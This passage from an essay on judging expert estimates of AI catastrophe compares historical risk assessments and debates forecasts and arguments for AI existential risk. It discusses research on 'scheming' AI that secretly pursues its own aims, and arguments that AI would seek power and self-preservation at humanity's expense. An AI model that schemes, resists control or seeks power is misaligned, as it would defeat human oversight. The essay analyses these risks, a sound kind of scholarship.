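The academics in the same interviews had often thought little about AI that improves itself. They described their institutions as sceptical after decades of broken promises about AI, and accustomed to peer review that rewards criticism. This scepticism could be healthy caution, but one participant said that academics felt they could not discuss the subject without risking their funding. If so, their silence is weak evidence that the risk is low, just as warnings from people whose salaries depend on the danger are weak evidence that it is high.

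Academics also depend on companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers. Of these, 12% became highly cited, compared with 2% of papers that declared no funding. Company-funded papers also cited one another about 2% more than they cited other work. The data cover only declared funding and end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

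Many critics of catastrophic predictions work in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Some think talk of extinction takes attention and money from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety and ethics researchers were about equally inward-looking. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from 5% of the papers. However, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the separation may be greater between teams than between ideas.

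Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. Much of this is probably harmless, since a paper on a technical method need not discuss the other field. Of the 163 papers that did engage, only 59 tried to build a joint approach. Ethics papers were more likely to attack the other side, and safety papers were more likely to coexist politely or look for common ground.

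Critics have incentives too. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers in top journals on the ethics and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. A critic who has built a reputation on calling the danger hype also risks that reputation if she changes her mind.

Some criticism does cross the divide. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue their own aims, with the discredited studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They note that most of the scheming papers were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. The minister can judge the safety community's openness partly by how its researchers respond.

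### Which arguments people find

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might resist control. Respondents also rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57.

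Field also found that 63% of the experts had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew the idea were less likely to think that people overstate the risk (a correlation of −0.23). He suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

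Causation could also run the other way, if people who find the case for alarm unconvincing leave before they learn its vocabulary. The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes this argument in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put comparable effort into finding arguments against. His colleagues compare this to Christian theology, where far more people work full time defending the faith than refuting it.

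Suppose 100 people hear the case for catastrophe. Ten find it plausible and work on it for 1,000 hours each, and 90 dismiss it after ten hours each. If every 100 hours of work produces one good argument, a newcomer will find 100 arguments for alarm and nine against. She would find the same numbers whether the risk was high or low, so she can't learn how high it is by counting arguments.

Sempere criticises confident predictions, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%, and he still considered the risk important. He also defends giving less weight to the arguments of people who seem less honest or open, which is a responsibilist way of weighing evidence. He lowered his estimate partly because he thought some organisers of workshops on rational thinking had used isolation and persuasion to recruit people to the cause. One commenter replied that neither of the two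 workshops he had attended seemed dishonest.

The same commenter thought critics had put in plenty of effort, but of the shallow kind that wins an argument at the office. He added that extra effort matters less now that the field is older, because the thousandth argument is less likely to change anything than the tenth. He also noted that anyone can examine the existing arguments directly, and he thought social pressure was stronger in the wider world, where the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction.

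His point about examining arguments directly is good, but this works best where readers can tell a sound argument from a merely polished one, which is hard when nobody can check the conclusions. Sempere's argument also doesn't show that the risk is low. His colleagues point out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up a large stock of replies to creationists.

Another commenter had settled near 5% by discounting the estimates of alarmed experts, and noticed that this habit rewards exaggeration. If everyone halves what the experts say, an expert who believes 40% has to say 80% for the public to settle on 40%. A third commenter saw little sign of such exaggeration, but suspected that people say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule something out.

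Selection affects the other communities too. People who expect disaster may refuse jobs at AI companies, and people who find the subject silly may never write a paper explaining why. The minister could correct for some of this by paying sceptics to spend a year developing their best case and paying safety researchers to spend a year developing the best case for the opposing side.

### Who answers for research by AI?

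AI systems now do part of this research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for instance, had the model GPT-6 Luna score how far each paper engaged with the other field. If it scored hundreds of papers wrongly, we would hold the two researchers responsible for choosing the model and for how they checked its scores.

Deciding whom to judge becomes harder when an AI system chooses the question, runs the experiments and writes the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, some philosophers think that testimony requires a speaker who takes responsibility for it, so AI-generated sentences are not testimony. Others would extend the theory of testimony to include them. In either case, a reliabilist can trust the report if the system usually gets such things right, which testers can check on questions with known answers. A responsibilist can credit or blame only the people who decided to rely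 on it.

The minister could require a named person to vouch for every report, but a signature gives little assurance if the signer could not have found a mistake. In Miller's example, Eddington at least knew which photographs he had left out. If an AI system discards data without recording why, perhaps nobody knows what it left out, so the minister should ask for a complete record of what it tried. She should also be wary of asking ten copies of the same system to check the report, because they are likely to share its blind spots.

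## How did earlier judgements of unprecedented dangers hold up?

Nobody can yet check a judgement about AI catastrophe, but people have judged other unprecedented dangers, and we know how some of those turned out. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Weapons scientists had to predict the fallout from hydrogen bombs, NASA had to estimate the chance of losing a Space Shuttle, and physicists had to decide whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. The minister can use these cases to check whether careful reasoning led to correct judgements, and whether anyone reached a correct judgement carelessly.

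### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Before the first test in July 1945, the project's physicists had satisfied themselves that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report in August 1946.

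In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the fusion dies out. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed the worst, roughly that nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses were still greater than the gains, though only about 1.6 times as great at the highest temperatures, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air that far. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They admitted that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and recommended more work.

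Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their analysis convincing but notes that it doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, reportedly gave an estimate to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. He said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, about this figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

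Countries have since set off hundreds of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including one of about 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tonnes of TNT), and the air has not caught fire. The safe outcome of the first test was much weaker evidence. It was almost certain whether the risk was zero or Compton's three in a million, so it could not have shown that his number was wrong.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller do well by both standards. A responsibilist can admire them for assuming the worst and for saying where their argument was weak. A reliabilist can point out that physicists had often succeeded by comparing energy gained with energy lost, and that the same laws apply in a fireball as in a laboratory. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton does badly by both standards, because he had no calculation to support his number and apparently never corrected it.

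### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *CASTLE BRAVO*, count about 665 islanders whom the fallout overexposed to radiation. A fisherman on a Japanese boat died after the test.

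The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The surprise is usually attributed to the lithium-7, which the designers supposedly neglected and which supplied much of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used this as its main example of a scientific model that left out something important.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Physicists had indeed misjudged how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion, and their estimate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when scientists at Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the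 equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The lithium story made the designers easy to judge because it suggested that they had overlooked something they could have measured. Without it, we can't say whether a more careful team would have avoided the mistake. A reliabilist has only slightly more evidence. Los Alamos had expected 10 megatons from Mike, its 1952 hydrogen device, and got 10.4, but Mike used a different kind of fuel, and one success isn't enough to show that the designers' predictions were reliable.

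The decision not to evacuate the nearby atolls is easier to judge. Before Mike, the planners knew they had no experience of fallout from such a large explosion. They moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship for three days. They also asked oceanographers and soil engineers whether the blast could start a tsunami, and two scientists studied whether its dust could cool the Earth. Mike caused neither, and most of its radioactive debris seemed to vanish into the upper atmosphere.

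The planners of the Castle tests took this as a reason to be less cautious. They also had tighter budgets and a policy of making every effort to avoid moving islanders. They expected Bravo to be smaller than Mike, so Mike may have looked like a safe upper limit. They studied the winds closely and correctly predicted where the worst contamination would fall. But Bravo's debris came down from the stratosphere much sooner than they expected, and heavy fallout reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 125 miles away.

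A responsibilist can fault this decision without knowing how the test ended. The planners were careful about the wind, but they carelessly relied on an inference from Mike to drop a precaution that had been easy to take. Mike had given them their only observation of fallout from a bomb of this size, and they did not understand that observation.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

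Earlier rocket flights provided some evidence about the shuttle's risk. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger engineers' warnings with warnings about AI, plays down the difference between the two cases because neither had large statistical trials. But the record of nearly 2,900 launches is far more evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe.

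The managers' reasoning about the rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets was worse. Hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it three times as deep as the worst erosion, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and that a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. Like Clifford's shipowner, the officials had treated past survival as a reason not to look into a fault.

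Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle's flight record was too short to show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. The first 24 flights were all safe, which had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, or about 1 in 68. The second was Columbia, lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing, although foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster.

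The fairest test leaves out the Challenger flight and those before it, since the accident may have influenced the engineers' answers to Feynman. The remaining 110 flights included one loss. The chance of exactly one loss is 37% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and 0.11% at management's 1 in 100,000, so it was over 300 times as likely on the engineers' figure. However, NASA redesigned the booster joints before these flights, so the engineers had been judging a more dangerous version of the shuttle.

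Feynman also judged parts of the Shuttle that had not failed. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, but he found that their safety rules had also been relaxed. Under the original rule, NASA could certify engines for a given running time only if sample engines had run twice that long without failure. For certain turbine blades, officials ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. By contrast, he praised the flight software, because a separate team tried to break every new version and treated any error it found as serious.

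### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar. Both thought theory made such a disaster extremely unlikely. They also argued from observation, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time and the Moon and stars have survived.

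Dar's group concluded from the observations alone that the risk over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by a world population of 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so he thought the limit alone could not show that the collider was safe. The group had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million decades, and a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade would give one expected destruction of the Earth in that time.

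Busza's group at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how they might have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have produced some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met only one such strangelet on average and would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore ruled out near-certain catastrophe, which nobody believed in, but was only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance, which was the risk that mattered.

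These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may well be zero. When Kent raised his objections, Busza's group withdrew its reassuring comments about the figures and relied on the theoretical arguments. But Kent believed the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. He wanted future reviewers to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, and he wanted some of them to be experts with no stake in the experiment.

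The collider ran for more than two decades without causing a disaster. That was 99.99% likely even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000, so it does not excuse the first review. Its conclusion was probably true and its theoretical argument probably sound, but the reviewers had not done the elementary arithmetic needed to judge how much risk is tolerable. A responsibilist could still give Busza's group some credit for correcting itself.

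### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned worries like Kent's into a formula. Suppose a safety report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but its authors may have made a mistake.

Let X be the disaster, A the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it is not. If the disaster happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

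P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose that an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The risk from the case where the argument is sound is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or just under one in a billion. The risk from the case where it is flawed is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, we could be about 99.9% confident that the argument had been flawed.

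Unprecedented disasters have no track record, but arguments do, because people regularly find mistakes in them. An assessor can use that record before any disaster happens. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. A reliabilist can count such errors, but she again faces the generality problem, because she has to decide which arguments resemble the one she is judging.

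An assessor can also look for mistakes separately in an argument's general theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, a distinction drawn by Ord and colleagues. If she is 99.9% confident in the theory, 99% in the model and 99.9% in the calculations, there is about a 1.2% chance that something is wrong. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps. The Dar group's analysis took about 30, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the analysis.

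Several separate arguments are better than one. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create black holes, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three replies. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each reply had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But the chance is higher when arguments share assumptions, as they often do and as Kent noted of the theory and the observations in the strangelet case.

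The formula gives especially strong reason to doubt very small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Believing that figure would require far more confidence that the argument contains no fatal mistake than anyone has reason to have.

The weak point in the formula is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Nobody can estimate it by counting cases, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made a mistake, the air would probably still not have burned, because they had exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. Critics also object that, by this reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since any proof that it is harmless might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible way for the pencil to end the world,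 dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. This seems right, but it means an assessor has to judge how plausible a danger is before using the formula.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even with a 90% chance that we should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. They were right to expect mistakes, since their lithium example turned out to be wrong. Kent's article also accidentally doubled one of the Busza group's limits, which he corrected only in 2015. Neither mistake undermines the main point of the paper it appears in, a reminder that most flaws do not matter much.

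Under the formula, doubts about an argument raise a low estimate by a larger factor than they reduce a high one. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, and that if one is flawed, the other analyst's figure is right. Ana's estimate more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.92%. Ben's falls slightly, from 3% to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 2.48%.

### Hindsight and forgotten cases

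Anyone who judges these people now knows how things turned out, and that is hard to ignore. If Bravo's debris had stayed in the stratosphere, hardly anyone would study the decision not to evacuate Rongelap. On the engineers' own figure, the Shuttle had about a one in four chance of flying all 135 missions safely. If it had, the engineers might have been remembered as alarmists.

Hindsight can also produce false explanations. People knew that Bravo had been more powerful than expected and that physicists had misjudged lithium-7, and they assumed that the misjudgement explained the extra power. This explanation spread through popular histories and Los Alamos's own documents for decades before anyone published a calculation that contradicted it. An assessor who blamed the designers for ignoring lithium-7 would have been wrong, despite having a specific explanation and feeling confident in it.

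The minister can reduce this problem by giving reviewers only the documents that existed on the day of the decision. She could also tell half of them that the project ended safely and the other half that it ended in disaster. If the second group finds the reasoning in the same documents much more careless, she will know roughly how much the outcome is affecting their verdicts.

Selection bias is harder to correct. We remember Bravo and Challenger because people died, and the fear of a burning atmosphere because it makes a good story. Few people remember the 1952 studies of whether the Mike test would cause a tsunami or cool the climate, and nobody would be left to remember a case that killed everyone. If 1,000 safety reviews each found a negligible risk, ten of them had a serious flaw, and two of those ten led to disaster, historians would write about the two. Readers might conclude that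 safety reviews are usually worthless, even though 99% were sound, and would never hear of the eight flawed reviews that happened to end well.

Ord and colleagues chose their examples to show how arguments fail, so neither those examples nor the four cases here can be used to estimate a failure rate. The minister would do better to draw 100 old safety reviews at random and pay specialists to look for mistakes in each, regardless of how each case turned out.

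## Which standard should apply to people who reason about AI catastrophe?

The minister has to decide what to do with Ana's 0.4% and Ben's 3% long before specialists could check 100 old safety reviews for her. She could ignore both numbers, since neither analyst has shown that they are reliable on this subject. She could judge the analysts by how carefully they worked, or look for evidence that they are reliable on closely related questions, such as the separate parts of each estimate. Or she could use reliability to decide whom to trust and care to decide whom to blame.

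### Ignoring the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for ignoring such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the forecasts. A tipster doesn't have to explain odds on the Kentucky Derby because people can ignore them, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes people a justification because it imposes the consequences of somebody's forecast on them.

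Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do. This works less well the less those cases resemble the new one, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is unlike anything that has happened. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

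Another way is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some predict when AI will match people by guessing how much computation a brain does, but such a prediction would not tell them whether people will keep control of AI.

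That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

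A record of good judgement, which we often use to settle disagreements like this, is not always enough. A brilliant election forecaster's record would not convince us if she announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record might not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, she is wrong only about the rarest 1% of events. For an event in that group with true probability *p*, her expected Brier penalty relative to the other forecaster is (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, the penalty is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single question by about a million times as much. They calculate that it would take around a trillion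 forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference.

That calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would agree on 99% of them, and luck would mostly affect both scores equally. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, and only the 800 or so about events rarer than 1% would help tell the forecasters apart. A forecasting organisation could ask 800 questions about bank failures and dam collapses to find out who tends to exaggerate small risks, but it still would not know whether those people also exaggerate the risks of AI.

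Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so they think someone who is unsure does best to report the high end of her range. But the rule rewards her for reporting the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 2.89%. The average is 1%, which may look inflated next to the middle value of 0.1% but is the chance she should give to the event.

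### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They describe the risk as possibly negligible and say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter, but she is right that these are claims about the future. A reader commenting on the original essay similarly asked how people who think the risk is unknowable can know that restrictions would make it worse.

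Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Hickman replies that words are even vaguer than numbers, since people disagree widely about what "very unlikely" means.

Hickman's example shows another advantage of numbers that she does not mention. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "tiny", "unlikely" and "a bit more worried", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

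Hickman also values forecasts because people can watch them change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Two weeks before the invasion, Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. The example makes a good case for forecasting wars, but the invasion question was answered within three months.

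The essay's advice on whose estimates to prefer is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who gave these estimates weight should favour the superforecasters, because specialists usually forecast worse than trained forecasters. But when the tournament's AI questions were scored in 2025, the experts had done better. This result does not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody has shown skill at predicting extinction.

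### Thorstad's criticism of the arguments

Ben could reply that he is offering arguments, not asking anyone to trust his record. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for catastrophe fall short. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and so end up taking it from humanity.

Thorstad points out that even if power is useful for almost any goal, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it no matter what they had to give up. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

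A theorem by Alexander Turner and his colleagues seems to help. In their model, an agent that shuts down reaches one state, while one that keeps running can reach many, so most possible ways of valuing the states favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy way to make them safe. If we reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states.

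He also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by counting the values it could have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his list of options would not make him more likely to choose a crime.

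This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that catastrophe is likely, but Ben needs much less. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of sufficiently powerful AI this century, he needs only a 6% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. That chance could be 6% even if the theorem fails to show that catastrophe is likely.

Thorstad's evidence about current systems is thin. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a goal, but what a system says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. Hadshar's 2023 review, summarised in AI Impacts' *A review of the empirical evidence for existential risk from AI*, found strong conceptual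 arguments that AI systems would seek power but no clear examples of it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that urges people to work on the problem, counts more recent evidence as support for the concern in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

### Thorstad's criticism of the forecasts

Thorstad is equally sceptical of the forecasts. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he says that a forecast reflects the truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. He thinks that when a question is very hard, the truth contributes little and we should almost ignore the forecast.

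Suppose only a tenth of the variation between forecasts of extinction reflects the truth. On hearing Ben's 3%, the minister should move about a tenth of the way from her own estimate to his on a logarithmic scale. If she began at 0.01%, his figure is 300 times hers, so she should multiply her estimate by 300^0.1, or about 1.8, to get 0.018%. If she began at 1%, she should end at about 1.1%. In both cases her answer depends almost entirely on her starting estimate. Thorstad accepts this, and says that his disagreement with effective altruists is entirely about such starting points.

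He also criticises a pattern that he calls regression to the inscrutable. He says effective altruists have looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, found that none is likely to kill everyone, and then placed most of the remaining risk on dangers that are hard to study, such as AI. Suppose someone gives 2% to each of five dangers, for a total of about 10%, and then rules out four of them. She should keep the fifth at 2%, and raise it towards 10% only if she had separate evidence for the total.

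Thorstad goes further and thinks the fifth should fall too. Facts about asteroids don't support that conclusion, because they aren't evidence about AI. But if the same people used the same methods for all five estimates, the four failures are evidence against those methods, which a reliabilist should take seriously.

Pierson and Gibert objected that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before Covid. Thorstad replied that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity's future, and that Covid was not one of these. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had once expected tiny self-replicating machines to kill everyone unless people built superintelligent AI in time, and later expected the AI itself to do so. Changing predictions in this way is a bad sign. The fact that no predicted extinction has happened is a weaker one, because nobody would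 be alive to check a prediction that came true.

### Do the sceptics need a track record too?

If a probability needs a track record behind it, a very low one needs it as much as a high one. Thorstad was reluctant to give a figure, but when pressed he put the risk of extinction this century a couple of orders of magnitude below the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six. That is about one in 600, and Thorstad has no more of a track record on extinction than Ord does. In its defense, he mentions that mammal species often last for millions of years and that he knows of only one that a disease wiped out, a rat on a single island. Those are good reasons to doubt extinction by pandemic, but they are weak evidence about AI, because none of those species built anything more intelligent than itself.

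Low estimates are also more sensitive to doubt than high ones, as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments implies. Someone who estimated 0.01% would have to be more than 99.6% sure that Ben's 3% was wrong, and nobody has enough evidence to be that sure.

Sceptics have also had to defend their views less. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues find in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that philosophers and other academics have done little to examine the popular sceptical arguments rigorously. Hadshar's review concluded that it is hard to be confident either that power-seeking AI is a large risk to humanity's survival or that it is no risk.

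Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for treating the two sides differently. People who want to restrict freedom are using high estimates to justify it, so they have to defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that they are biased upward. If anyone argued for restrictions based on low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine those just as closely.

This is reasonable as a rule about who must justify a law, but it doesn't make 0.01% any more credible than 3%. Governments also follow other rules. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. A decision-maker would start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then consider how humanity might be saved. Field notes that both undue scepticism and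 undue alarm could do harm. Choosing between these rules is a political decision about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and neither reliabilists nor responsibilists can settle it by assessing anyone's reasoning.

### Going by the care people take

If nobody can show reliability, the minister could judge advisers by how carefully they worked, and a responsibilist would not consider this second-best. Even Narayanan and Kapoor ask for something like this when they say forecasters should clearly explain their process and evidence in public so that policymakers can judge the justification. Thorstad's advice to get everything one can out of the evidence, and nothing more, closely resembles Montmarquet's account of sobriety.

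The most serious difficulty is that careful people disagree too much. The tournament's AI experts spent months on its questions, and the top of their middle range was still 48 times the bottom. Even if all of them were conscientious, most were far from the right figure, and the minister could not identify them by looking for more conscientiousness. Some may resemble Edith, whose diligence went into a worthless formula. Care also gives limited protection against a bias that a whole community shares, because a careful newcomer will read the community's best papers and consult its most respected members.

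A responsibilist can accept all this, because she never claimed that careful people would be right. She can still tell the minister to rule out anyone who won't say what would change his mind, or who gives an exact figure for something he has hardly considered. She can identify these faults without knowing the outcome. The minister then has a shorter list of advisers but no way to rank those who remain.

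### Looking for reliability nearby

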